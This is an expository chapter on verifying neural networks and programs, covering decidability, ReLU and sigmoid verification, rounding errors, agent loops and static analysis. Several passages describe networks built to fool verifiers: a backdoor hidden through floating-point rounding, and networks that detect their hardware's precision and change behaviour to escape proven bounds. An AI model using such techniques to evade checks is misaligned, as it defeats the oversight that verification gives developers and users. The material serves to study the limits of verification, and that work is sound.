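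Researchers are still far from fully explaining how models work. Anthropic's interpretability team previously tried mainly to understand models completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

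## Fixed neural networks: decidable in principle, costly in practice

Most networks in current AI systems are *feedforward*, meaning that numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers without looping back. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A network with fixed weights and a maximum input length therefore has finitely many possible inputs and finishes on all of them, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Any property of its outputs that an algorithm can test is decidable.

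### Trying every input

As with the two-byte program earlier, a verifier can decide such a property by running the network on every possible input. This doesn't require understanding the weights, but there are usually far too many inputs to test.

A network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A billion computers, each running a network a billion times a second since the Big Bang, would have processed about 4 × 10³⁵ inputs.

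The number of images to check depends on the property. Only 199,921 images differ from a given image in at most one pixel (counting the image itself), and a laptop can check them all. If every pixel may change by up to 8 grey levels, there can be about 5 × 10⁹⁶⁴ images.

These numbers make enumeration infeasible, but verification may not have to take that long. An algorithm that reads the weights can sometimes handle a vast number of inputs in one step.

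### ReLU networks over the real numbers

Most research on verifying networks treats inputs and weights as exact real numbers. A verifier then cannot check every input one by one, because there are infinitely many, but the mathematics is often easier.

A *ReLU* neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

```
a = ReLU(x - 1)
b = ReLU(x - 2)
y = 2a - 3b
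```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2 for any real x from 0 to 4. Each neuron is either on (positive) or off, which gives four cases:

| a | b | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 to 2 | 2x − 2 | 2, at x = 2 |
| on | on | 2 to 4 | 4 − x | 2, at the boundary x = 2 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

In each case y is a linear function of x, so its largest value is easy to find, and the claim is true. The slightly stronger claim that y always stays below 2 is false, but the only counterexample is x = 2, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

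Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ cases. Within each case, the network is linear, and *linear programming*, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the largest output exactly. Verification is therefore decidable for ReLU networks when the weights are fractions and the specification consists of linear conditions. Good tools avoid checking most of the cases. For example, proving that one neuron is always on for the inputs in question halves the number of remaining cases.

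Isac, Zohar and colleagues show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) how to build such a specification into the network. To check that a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, for example, they add the output −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b), which is 0 if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. With a few more neurons and one extra input, every linear specification can be reduced to whether a single output can reach 0. The same method can determine whether two networks ever disagree, such as a network and a compressed version of it.

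### Smooth networks and the exponential function

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The *sigmoid* function, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the similar function *tanh* rises from −1 to 1. Finitely many linear pieces can only approximate these functions.

Whether an algorithm can verify all such networks exactly is connected to an old problem in logic. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked in the 1950s whether this remains true if statements may also use the exponential function eˣ, and nobody knows. (With the sine function the answer is no, because its zeros make it possible to define the whole numbers and so to express Hilbert's tenth problem.)

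If Tarski's question has a positive answer, verification is decidable for sigmoid networks. We translate a network into Tarski's language by replacing each step y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ. The same approach works for tanh and *softmax*, the step in a transformer that turns scores into proportions.

Isac and colleagues also prove a converse. They assume a verifier for networks that use sigmoid, tanh and a third function, NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, combining the third function with the inverses of the first two gives the natural logarithm:

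sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x

With logarithms, a specification can express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. It can also express a restricted version of the exponential function, which earlier work showed is enough to answer Tarski's question. Verification is therefore decidable for networks that combine all three functions if and only if arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. The proof that decidable verification implies decidable arithmetic needs NLReLU, which is rare in practice. Verification might therefore be decidable for networks with only sigmoid and tanh even if Tarski's question has a negative answer.

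The difficulty is deciding whether two expressions are exactly equal. An algorithm can calculate both to more and more decimal places, and it will eventually detect a difference if there is one. But if they agree to a million places, they might still differ at the next. *Schanuel's conjecture* would help because it implies, roughly, that the exponential function satisfies only the algebraic equations that follow from its basic rules. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable if the conjecture is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, but it needs the same assumption. The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) derived another result from it in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

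This open problem hardly matters for engineering. *Verisig* (2018) proves that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions, and argues that larger ones become decidable if we tolerate a small error δ. Suppose we ask whether an output can exceed 0.9 and choose δ = 0.001. The algorithm either proves that the output cannot exceed 0.9 or reports that it can exceed 0.899. If the true maximum lies between the two, either answer is acceptable. An engineer who gets the second answer can treat the network as unsafe with little loss.

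### When the hardware rounds

A proof about real numbers may be false of the network that actually runs. The common single-precision format stores about seven significant digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of the operations then affects the result:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

Over the real numbers, both are 1. Ordinary training rarely produces weights this extreme, but someone who wants to deceive a verifier can choose them. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues used such weights to give a network a backdoor that a supposedly exact verifier missed because of its rounding errors. Making tiny random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but others may be possible.

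Rounding can also invalidate proofs about honestly trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for images that a verifier only just certified as safe from small changes. For some, they found a change within the permitted range that made the network misclassify the image. Tiny rounding errors were enough to make the proofs wrong because these images were so close to the limit of what the verifier would certify.

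More careful verifiers round every bound outwards, so the bounds are guaranteed to contain the exact real-valued output. Attila Szász and colleagues showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that the deployed network's output can still fall outside these bounds, because it is itself rounded. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of additions used by the machine running them, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to these networks.

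A verifier can allow for rounding error by leaving a margin. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.1, a proof that the exact value stays below 1.9 guarantees that the computed value stays below 2. The verifier can instead check the arithmetic that the chip performs, bit by bit. If a graphics processor may add numbers in several orders, the verifier has to cover each one. The number of possible orders is finite, so the problem stays decidable.

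*Quantized* networks, which store their numbers as small integers, largely avoid the problem because integer addition is exact unless a number gets too large for its format. But according to Isac and colleagues, verifying them against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. So the finite version, though decidable, may be harder than the idealised version with real numbers.

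### The cost and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in *NP* if every yes answer has evidence that can be checked efficiently, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether some input violates the specification, and a violating input is the evidence. *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP, since an efficient algorithm for one would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

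A translation from *3-SAT*, the best-known NP-complete problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". We can build a network that takes a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true:

1. For the condition above, add a neuron ReLU(q − p − r). If all inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Treat the other conditions similarly, and let the first output be the sum, which counts the failures.
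2. For each variable p, add the neurons ReLU(p − ½) and ReLU(½ − p). Their sum is ½ if p is exactly 0 or 1 and smaller otherwise. Let the second output add these up for all variables.
3. Ask whether any input makes the first output 0 and the second n/2. One does exactly if some choice satisfies all the conditions.

An efficient verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode 3-SAT problems. Efficient algorithms exist for some restricted types of ReLU network and specification.

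NP-completeness alone doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Researchers often get more precise estimates by assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Because the translation above uses few neurons, if ETH holds, verifying ReLU networks takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

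In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted ETH. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), slightly slower than n. A Claude model independently found another refutation, presented in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both have computer-checked proofs in Lean.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH, including the one for ReLU networks, have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that they may still hold for other reasons. The NP-completeness of ReLU verification never depended on ETH, so it still stands. A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would prove P = NP, and whether P equals NP remains open.

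The new algorithm probably doesn't speed up the verification of networks either. It gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Translating a network would probably create too many as well, because the individual bits of its arithmetic would need variables. Even for 3-SAT, the advantage is purely theoretical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

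### What current tools can prove

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. With 32 bits per input, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs and up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. The method still proved useful properties, including that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

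Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that tools like Reluplex and its successor, Marabou, are sound and complete for linear specifications but can take exponential time. Other tools calculate a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value, which is fast but sometimes too imprecise to settle the question. The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two approaches by calculating ranges first and splitting the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide.

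Since 2020, research teams have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each query has a time limit and a wrong answer loses far more points than a right one earns. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so size alone does not always prevent verification. However, the specifications for this network covered only pixel changes to particular images.

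Proofs are harder to get when every pixel may change. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained networks specifically to be easy to verify, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. When each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, they could prove that the network's answer stayed correct for about 63% of the test photographs. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figure for a second network was about 35%, with each proof covering up to 10³⁷⁸⁰ variants of one photograph. This second network classified only about 53% of unaltered photographs correctly because of the training, while ordinary networks exceed 95%.

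These proofs also do not cover new photographs. Proving that a network never mistakes a cat for a dog would require a formal definition of which images show cats.

Researchers have tried to shorten proofs about transformers by using an understanding of how the networks work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and find the exact accuracy. The researchers then looked for proofs of a lower bound on the accuracy that needed less computation. The transformers worked by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it, and a proof could use this to cover many inputs at once.

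The proofs that required less computation generally guaranteed a lower accuracy. The main problem was small, apparently random irregularities in the weights. A proof that doesn't examine them in detail has to assume the worst case for each one. These worst cases add up, although in the real network the irregularities' effects mostly cancel out.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Such proofs are a useful test of whether researchers have understood a network, but these networks had only 14,400 possible inputs. Nobody has produced comparable proofs for a large language model.

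### The objection that real computers are finite

Every real computer is finite, and people often argue from this that Rice's theorem doesn't matter in practice. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input, within 2ᵐ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it halts. The algorithm doesn't need much memory, because it can simulate two copies of the computer, one at twice the speed of the other, and check whether they are ever in the same state.

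This can take a very long time, because one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and for a gigabyte the number of states has about 2.4 billion digits. As with the time-limited gatekeeper, no general method is much faster than running the program. pron adds that work on one input does not generally make the next one faster to check. It also doesn't generally help that real programs are short compared with their number of states, or that programmers divide them into modules.

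pron also observes that we could add a counter to every loop and stop the loop after 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. Every program would then be certain to halt, but nobody would ever notice the difference, so this change can't have made the programs any easier to understand.

For example, a program might search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and crash if it finds one. If it uses 32-bit integers, we know it never crashes, because computers have checked all the numbers in that range. With 64-bit integers the question is also decidable, but the published checks stop at about 4 × 10¹⁸, short of the largest 64-bit integer.

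Because a fixed machine has finitely many states, verifying it is possible in principle, but this doesn't guarantee that it is practical. A large number of states also doesn't mean that verification must take a lot of computation. For example, a program that prints "ok" and stops is easy to verify no matter how much memory the computer has.

Undecidability returns if the guarantee has to cover finite machines of every size. This follows from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, mentioned earlier, that no algorithm can confirm every first-order statement that is true in all finite structures. The proof, from 1950, is another reduction from halting:

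1. Given a machine M, write a statement F that describes a finite grid of time steps and tape squares. F says that the first row shows M's starting position, that each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M halts in some row.
2. If M halts after 7,000 steps, a large enough grid makes F true. If M never halts, no finite grid does.
3. "F is false" therefore holds in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could confirm every such statement could confirm every case of running forever, which is impossible.

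*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Rice's theorem against a proposal to make AI verifiable by restricting it to finite machines that always halt. The paper accepts that each such machine is decidable, but argues that a self-improving AI needs a guarantee for any configuration it may adopt next.

This is a good argument against a general method for machines of unlimited size, but a single proof can cover every size of a particular design. For example, the Dafny proof about the addition program extracted from a neural network holds for numbers of any length. A developer can also cap the memory the system may use, even when it modifies itself, which leaves finitely many configurations.

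Similar undecidability does arise for some real networks. *Graph neural networks* process graphs, which are sets of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule, and a single network can accept graphs of any size. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is undecidable for certain graph neural networks.

### When a language model becomes an agent

A language model without tools belongs to the fixed class even if its output has no length limit. Suppose its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, holds 1,000 tokens, and it always picks the most probable next token. The next token depends only on the window, which has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so the model must eventually stop or start repeating itself. Agarwal therefore treats NP-hardness as the relevant limit for deployed language models with fixed windows and finite precision, and applies Rice's theorem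 only to systems that can carry out any computation.

An agent loop with external memory can be such a system, because the model can use a file as the tape of a Turing machine. At each call, the loop gives the model the current state and symbol, and the model returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Dale Schuurmans demonstrated this with an existing language model in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), without changing its weights. The universal machine that the model simulated has only 15 states and two symbols, so Schuurmans could test a finite list of prompts to confirm that the model followed the machine's rules. If the memory can grow without limit, this fixed model can carry out any computation.

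A tool that runs code gives an agent the same power more directly. Suppose a user tells a reliable agent to run program M on input x and then delete a folder. The agent deletes the folder exactly if M halts. So even for this one agent, no algorithm can decide for every task whether the agent will delete the folder. (Whether it deletes a folder on at least one task is a single question, and one test is enough to answer yes.)

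Verification can be undecidable for a different reason when a network controls a physical system. Isac and colleagues mention a proof that no algorithm can verify certain properties of behavior over time when a ReLU network repeatedly interacts with its environment. In a mathematical model with real numbers, a single number can store unlimited information in its digits and so serve as a Turing machine's tape, which is impossible with 32-bit numbers.

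Limiting the number of calls, the running time of each tool and the size of the memory makes questions about an agent's behavior decidable again, but enumerating every case becomes even less feasible. If an agent makes 100 calls and each returns 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. Many of these results also depend on websites or people that the verifier has no model of.

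A verifier can avoid modelling the memory and the tools by assuming that they might return anything. It then has to prove only that no possible content of the context window makes the model issue a forbidden command. If each reply has a maximum length, this is a decidable question about a fixed network. A proof covers runs of any length, even with unlimited external memory. However, this approach produces false alarms, since the verifier would reject an agent that issues a forbidden command only when given a window that could never occur. Like the monitors discussed earlier, the verifier would also have to recognise every indirect way of deleting the folder.

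## Static program analysis: false alarms and missed errors

*Static analysis* means examining a program's code without running it, usually to find errors such as a division by zero or to prove that there are none. Compilers do some of it, and large software companies run separate analysers on every change to their code. Whether a program can ever divide by zero is undecidable, which we can show by replacing the last line of W with a division by zero. An analyser that always stops must therefore raise a false alarm, miss an error or answer "unknown" on some programs. An "unknown" takes as much work to investigate as a false alarm, and users who ignore it may miss an error.

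### Computing with ranges

The standard theory of sound analysers is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Such an analyser follows the program's steps but works with descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. The simplest description is an interval. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d] and x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]. Each interval contains every value its variable can take, and perhaps some it can't. If no value in the intervals causes a given error, the program is free of that error.

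Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 in this program:

```
y = x - x
z = 1 / (y + 1)
```

The subtraction rule gives y the interval [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)], which is [−2, 2], so y + 1 lies in [−1, 3]. This interval contains 0, so the analyser warns of a division by zero. The warning is a false alarm because y is always 0 and y + 1 is therefore always 1. It arises because the rule allows one occurrence of x to be −1 while the other is 1.

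To remove the false alarm, the analyser has to track how values are related. If it stores y as a formula in x as well as a range, the two terms cancel and y is 0. It can also use *octagons*, which record limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. If a program copies x into t and later computes x − t, an octagon records that the difference is 0. Tracking relations takes a lot of computation, though. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so an analyser can track only some of them.

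Rice's theorem implies that every sound analyser that always stops raises some false alarms. But many of the false alarms engineers see come from shortcuts that keep the analysis fast, not from undecidability. For example, an analyser may raise a false alarm because it fails to work out that x − x is 0, which takes only simple algebra.

Loops need one more idea:

```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    i = i + 1
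```

The analyser starts with [0, 0] for i, and further rounds give [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. With a loop that never ends, this could continue forever. When a limit keeps growing, *widening* replaces it with infinity, here giving [0, ∞), so the analyser stops even on programs that run forever. Another round that takes the condition i < 1000 into account then reduces the interval to [0, 1000]. In more complicated loops, the interval may stay far too wide and cause a false alarm later.

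### The same step in a neural network

The same calculation gives bounds on a network's output. Take a network with one ReLU neuron and a connection that carries the input past it:

```
a = ReLU(x)
y = a - x
```

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative for x from −1 to 1. Interval analysis gives a range of [0, 1] for a and [0 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−1, 2] for y, so the proof fails. In fact, y is 0 when x is positive and −x otherwise, so its true range is [0, 1].

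The interval method again ignores the relation between the two terms of y = ReLU(x) − x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Therefore y is at least x − x = 0 and at most (x + 1)/2 − x = (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1. These two linear bounds give the exact range of y, from 0 to 1.

The bounds are exact only because the network is so small. In a larger network, each neuron that may be on or off usually makes the bounds a little too wide, and the next layer's calculation starts from those bounds. This is why complete network verifiers also split the problem into cases.

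### Astrée and flight-control software

Astrée is a sound analyser that checks C programs for run-time errors such as divisions by zero, overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses. Its development began in Paris in November 2001. Two years later, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, it proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. It analysed the program's 132,000 lines in 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus then used Astrée on the A380's control software before the aircraft first flew in April 2005.

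A result with no false alarms is unusual. According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Astrée raises fewer because its developers specialised it. It accepts only programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and it has special descriptions for digital filters, which are common in control software.

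Users may also have to adjust the analyser to their own program. Two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe in *Astrée* how they analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms, some of them from one small routine. When values passed through this routine, their calculated range grew by a factor of 200 or more, until Astrée could no longer rule out an overflow. Astrée's developers found that it was widening too often and added an option to widen half as often, and 327 alarms remained.

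The engineers had to examine every one of these alarms, because after each alarm Astrée assumes that the error did not happen. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with four places, and i can be anything from 0 to 10. Astrée warns about this line and from then on assumes that i is at most 3. On a real computer, a write outside the array might set a neighbouring variable to 0 and cause a division by zero on the next line, which Astrée would not warn about. Its guarantee therefore holds only once someone has either shown each alarm to be false or fixed the error behind it.

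Specialisation is harder for software that runs several tasks at once. The French research agency ANR reports in *INS* that after four years of work, a version of Astrée for such software could analyse a 1.6-million-line Airbus program, but it raised many alarms.

### How many false alarms engineers accept

Airbus needed a proof and could assign engineers to investigate every alarm, but most companies only want to find more bugs. Bessey, Block and colleagues turned a research tool into the commercial analyser Coverity, as they describe in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010). They never intended it to be sound, and it can skip anything that is too hard to analyse, even whole files. By the end of 2009, about 700 customers had used it on more than a billion lines of code.

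In the company's experience, a false-alarm rate above 30% easily leads people to ignore the tool and miss the real errors it reports. The company aimed for a rate below 20% and, when it had to choose, usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found. The first few reports mattered most, because if those were false, users decided the tool was no good.

Users also dismissed correct reports that they didn't understand. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. For many years Coverity had no checks for concurrency errors (errors that depend on the timing of several tasks), mainly because these were too hard to explain to users.

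Google counts a report as a false alarm if the programmer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the report is correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* calls this an "effective false positive". Google allows none in checks that stop a program from compiling, and fewer than 10% of reports in checks that comment during code review. If reviewers click "Not useful" too often, the team disables the analyser until its developers improve it. One correct check drew roughly one complaint a week until the team reworded its message.

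The timing of an analyser's reports can matter more than their accuracy. Facebook first ran its analyser Infer every night and assigned the reported issues to programmers, who fixed almost none of them, although the team estimated that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. It then had Infer comment on each change during code review, while the programmer was still working on it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the share of issues fixed rose to over 70% with the same analysis and the same false-alarm rate. Between 2014 and the article's publication in 2019, programmers fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer found.

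For security errors, Facebook accepted more false alarms, because a missed error could do more damage. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, could analyse 100 million lines of code in under 30 minutes and found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that the company measured. The company knew of about 11 errors that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't. Facebook could count only those found some other way, so the figure is a poor guide to how many Zoncolan missed in total.

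### Sound except for the difficult parts

Researchers call many analysers sound even though they ignore parts of the programming language. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs text as code. If the text arrives while the program is running, an analyser cannot inspect it beforehand. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` might change any variable it can reach, and would then raise alarms throughout the program. In practice, analysers often assume that `eval` does nothing. Java's *reflection* lets a running program choose which code to call by looking up its name, and analysers often treat it similarly.

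Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, call an analyser "soundy" if it covers all possible behaviour for most of the language but deliberately leaves out some features that experts know to be difficult. They knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without such omissions. They defend the practice because many uses don't require soundness and a fully sound analysis would often be too imprecise to help. But they want researchers to state what their analysers ignore and measure how much this matters for the programs they test. For example, an analysis that is sound except for `eval` can give a weak guarantee, because very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely.

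The exception would be especially serious for an AI agent that writes and runs its own code. That code does not exist when the analyser examines the agent loop, so an analyser that ignored it would miss much of what the agent can do. Astrée avoids the problem by accepting only a restricted language, which is not an option for an agent meant to write arbitrary programs.

### Reporting only real errors

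An analyser can guarantee that it raises no false alarms instead of guaranteeing that it misses no errors. Facebook's RacerD, which is part of Infer, looks for *data races* in Java programs. In a data race, two tasks access the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. In the year to March 2018, programmers fixed over 2,500 races that RacerD had reported.

RacerD, a static race detector, is not sound, meaning that it can miss races. Its developers tried two ways of making it miss fewer, but both produced too many false alarms. Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) therefore sought a guarantee against false alarms instead. In *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, they proved that a modified version, RacerDX, reports only real races for programs in a simplified language that has no recursion and lets a program take either branch at every condition.

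The first assumption does not hold for real programs. If a program accesses some memory only when a condition makes it safe, RacerDX may report a race on a path that can never happen. Engineers at Facebook said that most of their product code did not use such conditions to prevent races, which helps to explain why false alarms were rare. RacerDX also made roughly 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD on the programs tested. Gorogiannis and colleagues argue that RacerDX would still have found thousands of bugs, but the tool in use is RacerD, which does not have the guarantee.

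O'Hearn gave a general theory of proofs that errors are real in *Incorrectness Logic* (2020). Consider this program:

```
if x > 10: y = 0
else: y = 1
z = 1 / y
```

To prove a program correct, we describe its state at each point so that the description covers everything that can happen. Just before the last line, "y is between 0 and 5" is such a description. It does not prove that the division by zero can happen, because y = 0 might be an extra case that never occurs, like y = 3. Incorrectness logic instead requires that every state in the description can occur. "x is above 10 and y is 0" meets this requirement, so the error is real. The description may leave out other possible states, so an analyser can save time by ignoring the `else` branch, though it will then miss any errors there.

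A search can confirm this kind of error, so an analyser with unlimited time could report every real error without raising false alarms. Because a search cannot always confirm that the error is absent, an analyser that always stops must miss some real errors if it raises no false alarms.

The word "sound" is confusing because researchers use it in opposite senses. According to Smaragdakis (2016), a sound static analysis usually means one that catches all bugs, while a sound *dynamic* analysis, which observes the program as it runs, warns only of real bugs. Gorogiannis and colleagues note that some testing researchers also use the second sense. A sound tool's conclusions are true in both senses, but the conclusion is "there is no error" in the first and "there is an error" in the second. The avionics standard DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance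 Software*, requires that an analysis method never assert a property that does not hold. For a tool that certifies the absence of errors, this is the first sense.

| Analyser | If it gives no warning | If it gives a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Astrée | The program has no run-time errors of the kinds covered | The error may be impossible |
| A "soundy" analyser | The program has no such errors unless they involve the ignored features | The error may be impossible |
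| RacerDX | There may still be races | The race is real, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Coverity | There may still be errors | The error is probably real |

As verifiers, the first is sound, and the third is complete under its assumptions.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

An analyser such as Astrée has to find a true statement about the program, for example that i always lies in [0, 1000]. Checking a given statement is easier. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) formalises this comparison using a fixed list of possible statements about programs. An analyser takes a program and returns one statement from the list, while a verifier takes a program and a statement and answers "true" or "don't know". Both must always stop.

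We can use any analyser as a verifier by running it and checking whether the statement it returns implies the one in question. If the list of possible statements is finite, we can also turn any reasonable verifier into an analyser by trying every statement and returning the strongest that passes.

This can fail if the list is infinite. Suppose it contains "halts on input 0 within n steps" for every n, plus "true of all programs", a statement that always holds. A verifier can check any of the step limits by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the statement with the exact number of steps if the program halts on 0, and "true of all programs" if it doesn't. It would therefore decide whether the program halts on 0, which no algorithm can do for every program.

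Cousot and colleagues also prove a version of Rice's theorem for analysers. If the statements an analyser can return are about semantic properties and at least one is non-trivial, no sound analyser always returns the strongest true statement. So there is no best sound analyser, because adding a special case, as in the repair for `opposite`, can improve any sound analyser.

Loop invariants can come from an unreliable source, such as a language model, if a sound verifier like Dafny's checks them.

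### Language models and false alarms

Language models now help with static analysis, but often without such a check. Most commonly, a model reads an analyser's alarms and dismisses those that look false.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, examined 433 static analysis alarms from software at the Chinese company Tencent and found that 328 (76%) were false. The false alarm rate was over 90% before they removed alarms with incomplete information. Programmers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm.

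Asking a language model whether each alarm was real removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but also dismissed 16% to 38% of the real errors. A method called LLM4PFA instead uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the error, then uses the model to check whether they can all hold. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but still dismissed 12% to 25% of the real errors.

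With Claude Opus 4, for example, about 111 alarms remained, about 19 of them false. The false-alarm rate fell from 76% to 17%, below Coverity's target, at about 12 cents per alarm. But the method also dismissed about 13 of the 105 real errors. With GPT-4o, only about 7% of the remaining alarms were false, but the method dismissed a quarter of the real errors. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so current models may dismiss fewer real errors.

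The number of false alarms removed means little without the number of real errors dismissed with them. LineVul, an older machine-learning classifier in the same study, dismissed every alarm and was still correct on 76% of them, because that share were false. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports that adding a language model to the analyser Semgrep cut its false alarms from 225 to 20. That reduction alone does not show that the combination is better at finding errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents can filter out most false alarms from security analysers but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. It adds that evaluations of such combinations measure only the end result, without separating how a model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence.

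A model can also do part of the analyser's work. In the IRIS system, the model identifies which functions bring in untrusted data and which could do harm with it, and the analyser CodeQL then searches for paths from one to the other. According to *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius*, IRIS with GPT-4 found 28 more vulnerabilities than CodeQL alone, and its average share of false reports was 5 percentage points lower. This helps find bugs, but if the model misses a source of untrusted data, CodeQL won't search for paths from it.

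If a language model filters the alarms of a sound analyser, the combination is sound only if the model never dismisses a real error. Requiring a machine-checkable proof for each dismissed alarm, as in proof-carrying code, would keep it sound.

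## How often halting is hard to decide: typical and real programs

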